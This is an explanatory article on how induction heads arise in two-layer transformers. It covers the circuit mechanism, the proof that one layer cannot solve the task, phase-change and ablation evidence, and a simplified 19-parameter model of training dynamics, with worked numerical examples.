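# How induction heads emerge in two-layer transformers, and the few dimensions in which training produces them

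## What an induction head does and why it takes two attention layers

An induction head is a circuit that continues repeated patterns in a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind current language models. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the circuit raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next. It consists of two attention heads in different layers, where an attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., Anthropic, 2021) described the circuit based on an analysis of very small models. Some authors use the name for the second head alone.

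The circuit performs a simple form of in-context learning, which means using associations from the input without changing the model's weights. For example, if the first line of a story contains an invented surname, a model can often spell it correctly in the tenth line, although no weight stores that name. In-weights learning, by contrast, stores associations in the weights during training.

### Transformers and training, as far as the circuit needs them

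A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each position carries through the layers. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any depth as the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs. A layer normally has an attention part and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The basic circuit needs only attention, and much of the research uses attention-only models, which have no feed-forward networks.

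An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. The attention score between position i and position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j. Query and key are both linear functions of the stream, so the score has the form

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and W, the key-query matrix, combines the matrix that produces queries with the one that produces keys. Many models also divide the score by a constant, which W can absorb. The softmax function then turns scores into weights:

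aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

These weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to average the values, applies one more linear map and adds the result to the stream at position i. Causal masking limits the sum to positions up to and including i. Without it, a model in training could copy the token it should be predicting.

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Gradient descent starts from random weights. It repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers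 the loss. The induction head forms during these steps, without anyone designing it into the weights.

### The sequence A B C D A

Suppose a language model is given the sequence A B C D A, preceded by the usual start-of-text marker, and has to predict what follows the last A.

In the first layer, the work falls to a previous-token head. From each position its attention score is far higher for the position immediately before than for any other, whatever the tokens are. At B it therefore averages almost nothing but A, and it adds a copy of A's information to B's residual stream, in directions separate from those that hold B's own identity. The same happens all along the sequence:

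| Position | Token | Record from the first layer | Match with the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker (it can attend only to itself) | no |
| 1 | A | preceded by the start marker | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | D | preceded by C | no |
| 5 | A | preceded by D | no |

The second-layer head forms its query at position 5 from the token's own identity, A. It forms its keys from the records, so the score is high at position 2 and low everywhere else. If position 2 scores s and the other five positions score 0, the weight on position 2 is eˢ/(eˢ + 5), which is one sixth at s = 0, about 0.60 at s = 2 and about 0.97 at s = 5. The value at position 2 comes from B's own identity, not the record. The head carries this value to the last position, and the output matrix turns it into a higher logit for B.

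*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls this arrangement K-composition, because the keys of the later head depend on the output of the earlier one. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works on pairs that never occurred in the training data, which a stored table of word-pair frequencies would not cover.

### Two definitions that can disagree

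The mechanistic definition of an induction head is the pair of heads just traced and the connection between them. Olsson and colleagues wanted to study models of up to 13 billion parameters, whose weights are much harder to interpret, so they used a behavioural definition. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Random tokens have no grammar or facts, so repetition is nearly the only pattern the model can use to predict the next token. A head counts as an induction head if, on this input, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

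Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, score heads on the attention half of this test. They repeat a string of 50 random tokens and, for each token in the second copy, measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token after its first occurrence. The head's induction score is the average over 1,000 such strings and lies between 0 and 1.

Heads in the mechanistic circuit pass the behavioural test, but heads that work quite differently may pass it too. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that adds position information to the residual stream. In this mechanism, the first head attends from the final A to the earlier A and copies its position, 1. The second head shifts that position by one and attends to position 2. The model still predicts B, but it doesn't use a record of the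 form "preceded by A".

Other heads pass the test but mainly do something else. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 40-layer model that follows a sentence through English, French and German versions and attends to the word that should come next in meaning. Its prefix-matching score on random tokens is 0.85. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* plausibly suggests that a head with a complicated function may fall back on induction when the input is meaningless, because no other regularity is available. The essay also notes that the mechanistic account is incomplete even in two-layer models. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the account by causal scrubbing, which replaces internal activations with others that the account treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour survives. They found that the heads use many more paths than the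 two-head account includes, including some that match prefixes longer than one token.

A high score on repeated random tokens is therefore a reason to inspect a head, but it does not prove how the head works. The mechanistic definition covers fewer heads, but it identifies the specific weights that a theory of how training produces the circuit needs.

### Why one layer fails

In a single attention layer, the keys are computed directly from the embeddings, so the key at position 2 encodes B and its position but not the token before it. The query from the final A can match the earlier A, but the value there encodes A, and the head needs to copy B. To attend to B, the head would need a score that depends on the token before B, but the score xᵢᵀ W xⱼ depends only on the embeddings at positions i and j.

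Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, make this precise. Their task takes n tokens and asks, at every position, for the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or for a blank symbol if there was none. They prove that if a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of numerical precision solves this task, even over an alphabet of three symbols, then

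h · m · p = Ω(n)

With one layer, the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the precision must grow at least in proportion to the input length n. Two layers can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision of order log n, provided the alphabet has at most n symbols. The size required with one layer is therefore exponentially larger than the size that suffices with two.

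The proof uses the transformer to construct a message from one person, Alice, to another, Bob. Alice holds k bits, and Bob wants the bit at an index between 1 and k that only he knows. Only Alice can send anything, and because she does not know the index, she must send at least k bits. The proof interleaves their inputs into one sequence of length n = 2k + 1. Each of Alice's bits follows a symbol of Bob's, which is "?" at his chosen index and 0 elsewhere, and a final "?" ends the sequence. If Alice holds 1, 0, 1 and Bob's index is 2, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The correct output at the final "?" is the token after the earlier "?", which is 0, Alice's second bit.

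In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the final "?" is a ratio of two sums over positions, and every term depends on the token at only one position. The terms can therefore be divided into Alice's and Bob's. For each head, Alice can compress her terms into one averaged value vector and the logarithm of her total weight, which takes a number of bits proportional to m · p. Bob adds his own terms and reads off the answer. If a one-layer transformer with a small h · m · p solved the task, Alice could send fewer than k bits, which is impossible. This argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions can also contain the preceding symbol, which is Bob's, so she can no longer compute her terms alone.

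The theorem holds for any query, key and value functions and any final decoding step, so adding a feed-forward network after the attention layer would not help. But it only bounds the size a one-layer model needs and does not describe what training finds. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads, an embedding dimension of 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, the product of heads, embedding dimension and precision is about 147,000, well above the context length, so the bound hardly rules out induction in these models. Experiments showed that they never developed the ability, and the theorem alone does not explain why.

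*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward networks can perform the basic task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough for the harder version, which matches on the last k tokens, for every k.

### The phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In the models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then barely changed. (For the small models, their technical details give a window of about 1 to 3 billion.) A difference of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half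 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Heads that pass the behavioural test formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump, a short stretch of visibly steeper improvement. They called this episode a phase change, and it did not occur in the one-layer model.

Individual predictions changed as one would expect from an induction head. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

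Coincidence in time leaves open what caused what, and so the group also intervened. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a trainable number, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The key at B now contains A, so every head has the information that a previous-token head would supply. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than they did without the change. I think this is the most informative experiment about training because it changes whether and when the ability forms, whereas removing a head from a trained model shows only that the model now relies on that head.

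For small models, there is also direct causal evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models and found that almost all of the in-context learning, by their measure, came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward networks, the same experiment shows that induction heads contribute, but it is only suggestive about whether they contribute most. For the large models, of up to 13 billion parameters, they did not remove heads and had at most 15 snapshots of each training run, so the evidence is correlational. They note that the phase change might instead be the point at which a model first combines layers at all, with induction heads as one of several results.

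### How much of in-context learning induction heads explain

Based on this evidence, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt tested this hypothesis against an alternative, function-vector heads, in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The output of a function-vector head carries a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt of worked examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

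Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap little. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranks in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score. But the two scores correlate, which made the results of earlier removal experiments misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa, and measured accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

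Much of the conflict with the earlier work arises because the groups measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, they found the opposite ranking in models above 345 million parameters. Induction heads mattered more in those models, though the margin shrank as models grew. The broad hypothesis therefore fails for few-shot tasks in larger models, but the finding about small attention-only models still holds.

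Induction heads may still affect how function-vector heads form. In the seven models with saved training checkpoints, many function-vector heads first had high induction scores and later lost them, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They removed heads after training, so their experiments cannot show whether induction heads play this role during training. Some function-vector heads also never had high induction scores.

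### Why training finds the circuit, and why abruptly

Gradient descent changes each weight according to its immediate effect on the loss, so it is puzzling that it can learn a circuit whose two parts depend on each other. The records of a previous-token head bring little benefit until a later head matches against them, and the later head has nothing to match until those records exist. Yet *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports the same sudden drop in loss in small transformers trained on an artificial task, coinciding with the formation of the circuit. Barez and colleagues note that many heads develop gradually in such controlled settings, and that the sharp transition comes from their combined effect.

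In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study a model that is simple enough for proofs and whose training stays in a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. Their work lets us ask precisely why gradient descent arrives at this pair of heads, and why the loss barely moves for a long time and then suddenly falls.

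## The weight matrices of a trained induction head

Before proving anything, Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on a task that requires in-context learning and examined its weights. To build each sequence, they drew 16 different tokens from a vocabulary of 32, grouped them into eight item-label pairs, and repeated one of the items at the end as the query. The model had to predict the query's label.

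The pairings change with every sequence, so memorising them would not help the model. About 10²³ sequences are possible, and training used 153,600 of them. A model that used only the query token would have a loss of ln 31 ≈ 3.43 nats, because any of the other 31 tokens could be the label. Guessing among the eight labels in the sequence gives a loss of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats. To get a lower loss, a model has to identify which label is paired with the query.

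The transformer has one attention head per layer and a linear output layer, with no MLPs and no normalisation. It is otherwise standard. Each head has separate query, key, value and output matrices, and the model adds a learned embedding for each of the 32 positions to the embedding of the token there. The residual stream and the heads both have 2,048 dimensions, which gives the model about 34 million weights. Muşat and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, and trained for 300 steps with 512 new sequences each. Only the prediction at the last position counted towards the loss.

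Each 17-token sequence starts at a random point within the 32 positions. The same position can therefore hold an item in one sequence and a label in another, so the model can't learn a fixed role for each position.

### Making the weights readable

The individual entries of a trained weight matrix mean very little, because rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the other matrices to compensate changes the entries but not the function the model computes. The attention scores also stay the same, so it makes sense to express the weights in terms of scores.

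Write t for token embeddings, p for position embeddings and W₁ for the key-query matrix of the first layer. If token a stands at position i and token b at position j, the score that position i gives to position j is

(t_a + p_i)ᵀ W₁ (t_b + p_j) = t_aᵀW₁t_b + t_aᵀW₁p_j + p_iᵀW₁t_b + p_iᵀW₁p_j

Each of the four terms depends on one property of the attending position and one property of the attended position. Let T be the matrix whose columns are the 32 token embeddings, and P the matrix whose columns are the 32 position embeddings. The products TᵀW₁T, TᵀW₁P, PᵀW₁T and PᵀW₁P are four 32 by 32 tables that contain every value the four terms can take. For example, row 7, column 6 of PᵀW₁P is the amount added to position 7's score for position 6, whatever the tokens are. W₁ has about 4.2 million entries and the tables have 4,096 in total, but the tables determine the first layer's attention exactly,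 because that layer only receives sums of these 64 embeddings.

The second layer also receives the first head's output. Call the product of a head's value and output matrices V₁ for the first head and V₂ for the second. When the first head fetches a token with embedding t, it writes V₁t into the stream. Only four subspaces of the residual stream can therefore ever contain anything:

| Subspace | Directions | Content at a given position |
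|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | t, p | its own token and position |
| First-head output | V₁t, V₁p | tokens and positions that the first head fetched |
| Second-head output | V₂t, V₂p | tokens and positions that the second head fetched |
| First-head output, fetched by the second head | V₂V₁t, V₂V₁p | records from other positions |

Each subspace has at most 64 dimensions, so all four together occupy at most 256 of the 2,048.

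The second layer's attention scores can depend on four kinds of information at each end (own token, own position, fetched token and fetched position), which gives 16 tables. The output matrix uses eight kinds of information, which adds eight tables. Together with the first layer's four, these 28 tables contain 28,672 numbers, which determine the model's output for every possible input.

A full description of this kind is feasible only for very small models. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of routes through ℓ layers with H heads each as (H + 1)^ℓ, because information either passes through one of the heads in a layer or skips the layer. A model with two layers of one head each has the four routes above. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads each has about 23 trillion, although one could still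 compute the table for any particular pair of heads.

### The diagonals

In the trained model, three of the 28 tables dominate, one for each layer and one for the output.

In the first layer, the large entries of PᵀW₁P lie just below the main diagonal, where the row is position i and the column is position i − 1, so this is a previous-token head. The model learns its position embeddings from scratch, and the embeddings of neighbouring positions, such as 6 and 7, are unrelated at the start. Training therefore has to establish the relation for each neighbouring pair separately.

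In the second layer, whose key-query matrix is W₂, the dominant table is TᵀW₂V₁T. Its rows correspond to the attending position's own token, and its columns to the token that the first head copied to the attended position. The large entries lie on the main diagonal, so a query from token A gives a high score to any position to which the first head copied A.

The third table is UV₂T, where U is the output matrix. It is also diagonal, so when the second head attends to a token, that token's logit goes up.

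At the label's position, the stream contains both the label and the record of the item before it, and the second head copies both. The copied record lies in the fourth subspace, where the output matrix has no comparable diagonal. If the label and the record were copied into the same directions, the model would raise the item's logit along with the label's.

A transformer with position embeddings could also solve this task by fetching the position of the earlier A, the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues found evidence of in GPT-2. Behavioural tests can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because both complete the pattern, but the tables can. If the model fetched positions, the first layer would have its diagonal in the token table TᵀW₁T, and the second layer would have large entries just above the main diagonal in PᵀV₁ᵀW₂P, the table that compares a fetched position with the attended position's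 own. The trained model instead has the arrangement described earlier.

### A version with four tokens and four positions

The same arrangement fits into a model with tokens A, B, C and D and four positions. Let all tables be zero except the three dominant ones, and give these a strength of 5. In the first layer, the position table is then as follows, with a row for each attending position and a column for each attended one:

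| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p₂ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p₃ | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The second layer compares the attending position's own token (rows) with the token in the attended position's record (columns):

| | record A | record B | record C | record D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| own B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| own C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
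| own D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The output table contains the same numbers. Its rows are the possible next tokens and its columns are the tokens the second head fetched.

The sequence C A B A should continue with B. The next table shows how both layers process it. The last two columns give the scores and weights that the final A assigns in the second layer.

| Position | Token | First-layer weights on positions 1 to 4 | Share of A in the record | Score | Weight |
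|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1, –, –, – | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | 0.993, 0.007, –, – | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007, – | 0.987 | 4.93 | 0.978 |
| 4 | A | 0.007, 0.007, 0.980, 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

Position 3 has a score of 5 × 0.987 = 4.93 and receives nearly all of the attention, so the second head fetches B with a weight of 0.978. The output table multiplies this by 5, which gives B a logit of 4.89, and no other token's logit exceeds 0.08. The final softmax assigns B a probability of about 0.98.

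The three tables alone do less well on A B C A. Position 1 has no predecessor, so the first head can attend only to position 1 itself, and the record there is A. The record at position 2 is also A, correctly. The query therefore matches both positions almost equally, and the model gives A a probability of 0.48 and the correct answer, B, 0.44. In a language model, a start-of-text marker prevents this problem, but the sequences of Muşat and colleagues begin directly with an item. If they chose each item as the query equally often, the query was the first item in one sequence out of eight.

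A small addition breaks the tie. The label is never the query token, so the output matrix can use the query token to lower that token's own logit. In the small model, a diagonal of −5 in the table UT raises the probability of B to about 0.85. Some of the weaker structure in a trained model may therefore be useful, even though the three large diagonals produce most of the induction behavior.

### Noise, width and missing components

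The trained tables are less clean than these. Muşat and colleagues attribute some of the noise to the random initial weights and the random sampling of training sequences. Many entries also have no effect on the loss, because causal masking excludes everything above the main diagonal of the position table and two positions more than 16 apart never occur in the same sequence. The loss gradient therefore does not directly change these entries. Weight decay hardly removes them either, since at these settings it shrinks a weight by only about 0.3% over the whole run.

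Even along the subdiagonal, some entries get more training than others. If all 16 placements of a sequence are equally likely, positions 16 and 17 hold a label in half of the sequences, but position 2 does so in only one sixteenth. The entries near the ends are therefore probably less reliable.

The width of the residual stream makes the pattern much easier to learn. The embeddings start as random vectors, and in 2,048 dimensions two random vectors are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in either direction. Training can then raise one entry of a table and barely disturb the others. If the embeddings were exactly orthogonal and of length one, a subdiagonal of strength c would correspond to

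W₁ = c Σᵢ pᵢ pᵢ₋₁ᵀ

with one term for each pair of neighbouring positions, and so some theorists describe such matrices as associative memories. In 64 dimensions the typical cosine would be about 0.125, and the 256 directions could not all be independent. Language models are in this more crowded situation, with tens of thousands of tokens in a stream of perhaps a few thousand dimensions.

Their heads are also much narrower than their streams. A head's dimension limits the rank of its key-query matrix. An exact diagonal over 32 tokens needs a rank of 32, which a head with 2,048 dimensions can provide, but a head with 64 dimensions cannot produce an exact diagonal over 50,000 tokens. It can still work if each token matches itself better than any other token, but the table would look far messier.

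MLPs and layer normalisation would make the weights harder still to interpret. Muşat and colleagues left out MLPs because the task does not need them. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the stream, so its output is not in general a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token and position, and the list of subspaces would be incomplete. Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position by its own size, so the same table entry would contribute different amounts to the score in different contexts. Muşat and colleagues state that their later results about training extend to transformers with both components, but those results concern which weights training can reach, and this requires less than describing a model's behaviour completely in a few tables.

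The experiment is therefore good evidence that a standard optimiser, starting from random weights, can find the textbook circuit in a favourable setting. It also suggests that three numbers, the strengths of the diagonals, might describe most of what training does. The final weights can't establish this because they don't show the path training took. To follow that path mathematically, Muşat and colleagues used a simplified model in which the subspaces are separate by construction and each layer has a single trainable matrix.

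## A simplified task and model described by nineteen parameters

The simplified task keeps the item-label pairs and the repeated query of the earlier experiment, but it has no vocabulary. For every sequence, Muşat and colleagues draw N items a₁ to a_N and N labels b₁ to b_N, each a new vector of D random numbers. The last position repeats one of the items, a_q, and the model has to output the vector b_q. The loss is the squared distance between the target and the output ŷ:

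L = ‖b_q − ŷ‖²

In the experiments the entries are independent standard normal numbers, so an output of zero costs D on average.

No vector ever recurs, so in-weights learning, which stores links between items and their labels, cannot help. Earlier work on similar tasks had to deal with both in-weights and in-context learning. Reddy's *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) found that an induction head emerged abruptly in a minimal attention-only network and then competed with in-weights learning.

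### Positions without addresses

The model also needs to know which label belongs to which item. Each item therefore carries a position vector pᵢ, again D random numbers, and its label carries M pᵢ. The matrix M swaps the two halves of a vector. If D is 4 and p is (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.5), then M p is (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, −1.2). The query has zeros in place of a position vector. The rows of the input are thus

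item i: [aᵢ | pᵢ]  label i: [bᵢ | M pᵢ]  query: [a_q | 0]

and a sequence is a table X with 2N + 1 rows and 2D columns.

Swapping the halves twice restores the original vector. If a head applies M when it compares position vectors, the score that label i gives to item j is therefore

(M pᵢ)ᵀ M pⱼ = pᵢᵀ pⱼ

For a label and its own item, this is the squared length of pᵢ, which is D on average. For a label and any other item, it averages zero, with a typical size of √D. With D = 16, these values are about 16 and ±4. The score from an item to its own label would be just as high, but causal masking excludes it because the label comes later.

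M is the same in every sequence, so the first layer can learn to apply it. The position vectors change with each sequence, so no fixed vector stands for position 8, for example, and the model can't learn to look there. Muşat and colleagues stress that this holds even when the query always refers to the last pair, as it does in their analysis of training time. They compare M to sinusoidal position embeddings, the fixed wave patterns used in the original transformer, where a step of one position also corresponds to a fixed linear map.

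This greatly simplifies the first layer's task. The full transformer had to relate each pair of neighbouring positions separately, whereas here a single number, the strength of M, covers all the pairs. The resulting head is slightly more limited than a previous-token head. It connects each label to the item before it, but it doesn't connect an item to the preceding label because their position vectors are unrelated.

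### Layers that append their outputs

The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer:

H₁ = [X | σ(X W₁ Xᵀ) X]

H₂ = [H₁ | σ(H₁ W₂ H₁ᵀ) H₁]

Ŷ = H₂ W₃

The vertical bar places two tables side by side, and σ is the softmax with causal masking, applied to each row of scores. The first layer uses W₁ to compute the scores, averages the rows of X with the resulting softmax weights, and attaches each average to the right of the existing row. The second layer does the same with the wider rows. Row width therefore grows from 2D to 4D to 8D, and neither layer overwrites existing entries. The prediction ŷ is the last row of Ŷ.

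This design goes back to *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), in which Friedman, Wettig and Chen set out to train transformers that they could translate into readable Python code. They gave each head its own slot in the residual stream by appending its output to the stream. They point out that this is the same as padding the output with zeros and adding it. Their first example was an induction head trained on sequences of letters and numbers. The translated program looks up the token before each position, then searches for a number preceded by the current letter.

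In Friedman and colleagues' version, a head reads selected variables and writes one new variable. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) instead let each head copy the whole row, and formalised the result as the disentangled transformer. They merged the query and key matrices and absorbed the value matrices into the output matrix. They proved that this architecture is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer, although each layer multiplies the disentangled transformer's width by one plus the number of heads.

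Papers encode positions differently. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses relative encodings, which depend on the two positions being compared. Nichani and colleagues give each position its own fixed vector. When they trained their model, the same three blocks dominated as in the full transformer of Muşat and colleagues, but with 20 positions, the first block was a 20 by 20 table. Random position vectors and M reduce that table to one number.

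The weights of the simplified model are easy to count. W₁ is a 2D by 2D matrix, W₂ is 4D by 4D and W₃ is 8D by D, which gives

4D² + 16D² + 8D² = 28D²

For D = 16 this is 7,168 weights. They form 28 D-by-D blocks, one for each of the full transformer's 28 tables, but in the simplified model the blocks are the weights themselves.

### The block matrices

Muşat and colleagues prove that, if training starts from zero weights and uses the population loss (the average over the whole data distribution), 14 of the 28 blocks stay at zero. This also requires isotropic data, meaning that rotating all the vectors of one kind together leaves the distribution unchanged. Each of the other blocks is a multiple of the identity matrix I or a combination of I and M. In the first layer, with the attending position in the rows and the attended position in the columns, the result is:

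| W₁ | content | position |
|---|---|---|
| **content** | α₁I | 0 |
| **position** | 0 | α₂I + α₃M |

"Content" is the half of a row that holds an item or a label. After the first layer, each row also has a record, the average that the first head fetched, which again has a content half and a position half. The second layer can compare any of these four parts:

| W₂ | content | position | record: content | record: position |
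|---|---|---|---|---|
| **content** | β₁I | 0 | β₂I | 0 |
| **position** | 0 | β₃I + β₄M | 0 | β₅I + β₆M |
| **record: content** | β₇I | 0 | β₈I | 0 |
| **record: position** | 0 | β₉I + β₁₀M | 0 | β₁₁I + β₁₂M |

The output matrix stacks eight blocks, one for each part of the final row:

W₃ = [γ₁I | 0 | γ₂I | 0 | γ₃I | 0 | γ₄I | 0]ᵀ

The three α, twelve β and four γ are the 19 pseudo-parameters. Their number does not depend on D or N.

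In the first layer, a positive α₁ makes a position attend to positions with the same content. Every position matches itself, and only the query also matches another position, the earlier occurrence of its item. α₂ compares position vectors directly. Each position has a different vector, so α₂ mainly raises or lowers a position's attention to itself. α₃ makes each label attend to its item.

**Second layer.** The loss depends only on the output at the last position, so only the query's second-layer scores matter. β₁ draws the query's attention to the earlier copy of the item, which is the wrong position because the answer is the label. β₂ compares the query with the records and draws attention to the position whose record contains the same item. β₇ and β₈ compare the content in the query's own record with the content or the record at other positions. β₉ to β₁₂ do the same with the position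 half of that record, with one parameter per comparison for matching the vectors directly and one for matching them with their halves swapped.

β₃ to β₆ multiply the query's own position vector, which is zero. They cannot affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and they never move. At most 15 of the 19 parameters can therefore change during training on this task.

**Output.** γ₁ adds the query item to the prediction, γ₂ adds the content of the query's record, γ₃ adds the content the second head fetched, and γ₄ adds the records fetched with it. Negative values subtract these vectors, which can remove unwanted parts of the prediction.

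The parameters α₃, β₂ and γ₃ together make an induction head. From here on, α, β and γ without an index refer to these three.

### Two pairs, traced through the model

In an example with N = 2 and the query a₂, α = β = 5, γ = 1, and the other 16 parameters are zero. All vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, so a perfect match scores exactly α or β. (With standard normal vectors and D = 16, squared lengths are about 16, so an α of roughly 0.3 would produce the same score.) No position may attend to itself, as in the proofs of Muşat and colleagues about training time. They note that this is not standard practice but simplifies the mathematics.

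| Position | Content | Position vector | Content of the record | Score from the query | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | p₁ | empty | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | b₁ | M p₁ | a₁ | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | a₂ | p₂ | 0.5 a₁ + 0.5 b₁ | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | b₂ | M p₂ | 0.987 a₂ + 0.007 a₁ + 0.007 b₁ | 4.93 | 0.979 |

In the first layer, position 4 gives position 3 a score of 5 and the two earlier positions a score of 0, so the weight on a₂ is e⁵/(e⁵ + 2) ≈ 0.987. Position 3 has no match and averages what came before it. In the second layer, the query a₂ finds itself only in the record at position 4. The score there is 5 × 0.987 = 4.93, and the softmax turns it into a weight of 0.979. The prediction is

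ŷ = 0.979 b₂ + 0.007 (a₁ + b₁ + a₂)

and the loss is about 0.0006. If γ were zero, the output would be zero and the loss 1. If β were zero, the second head would average all four positions, and the loss would be 0.75 whatever the value of α.

Setting α to zero does less damage. Position 4 then averages the three positions before it, so its record still contains a third of a₂, and β alone puts a weight of 0.64 on the correct label. The weight is this high only because the context is short. With eight pairs, β = 5 and α = 0, the weight on the correct label is 0.085, barely above the 0.0625 of a uniform average. Raising α to 5 increases it to 0.87.

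If the query were a₁ instead of a₂, the record at position 3 would be half a₁, and the second head would put a weight of 0.91 on b₁ and 0.07 on a₂, the wrong vector. Fixing the query to the last pair avoids this, because only the correct label can then have the queried item in its record. Ordinary masking, which lets positions attend to themselves, also lowers the weight on the correct label. a₂ then also appears in the records at position 3 and at the query, and the weight on b₂ in the original example falls to about 0.90. Most of the remaining weight goes to copies of a₂, which a small negative γ₁ could subtract from the output.

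Setting α₁ = β₁₀ = 5, γ₃ = 1 and the other parameters to zero gives a different solution. In the first layer, the query attends to the earlier a₂ and copies its position vector p₂. In the second layer, β₁₀ swaps the halves of p₂ and matches the result to the label that carries M p₂. The weight on b₂ is 0.977, almost the same as before. This solution is the counterpart of the position-copying mechanism suspected in GPT-2. The block structure therefore doesn't determine which circuit training produces, and only the dynamics within the subspace can explain why α₃ and β₂ grow.

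### What the simplifications leave out

Muşat and colleagues call their architecture simplified but equally powerful. They justify the separate slots in its residual stream by arguing that a very wide ordinary stream behaves in much the same way, because all its activations become almost orthogonal. This argument fits the 2,048-dimensional transformer they trained first better than it fits language models. Nichani and colleagues proved that the two architectures can compute the same functions, but their weights can still follow different paths during gradient descent.

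Merging the key and query matrices is common in theoretical work, but Muşat and colleagues say that practitioners avoid it because of the computational overhead. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a merged matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while separate matrices for a head of 128 dimensions have about one million in total. Merging also affects training, because the gradient of each separate matrix is proportional to the other matrix, so if both started at zero, neither would ever change. The theorem requires starting from exactly zero, which works only because each layer has a single matrix.

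They give no separate reason for using one head per layer, though their full transformer needed only one. If a layer had several identical heads that all started at zero, the heads would receive identical gradients and stay identical. Nichani and colleagues name this symmetry as the main obstacle to analysing their own multi-head model. The simplified model omits MLPs for the same reason as the full transformer. It also uses random vectors instead of learned embeddings, so training doesn't have to shape the representations that the heads compare.

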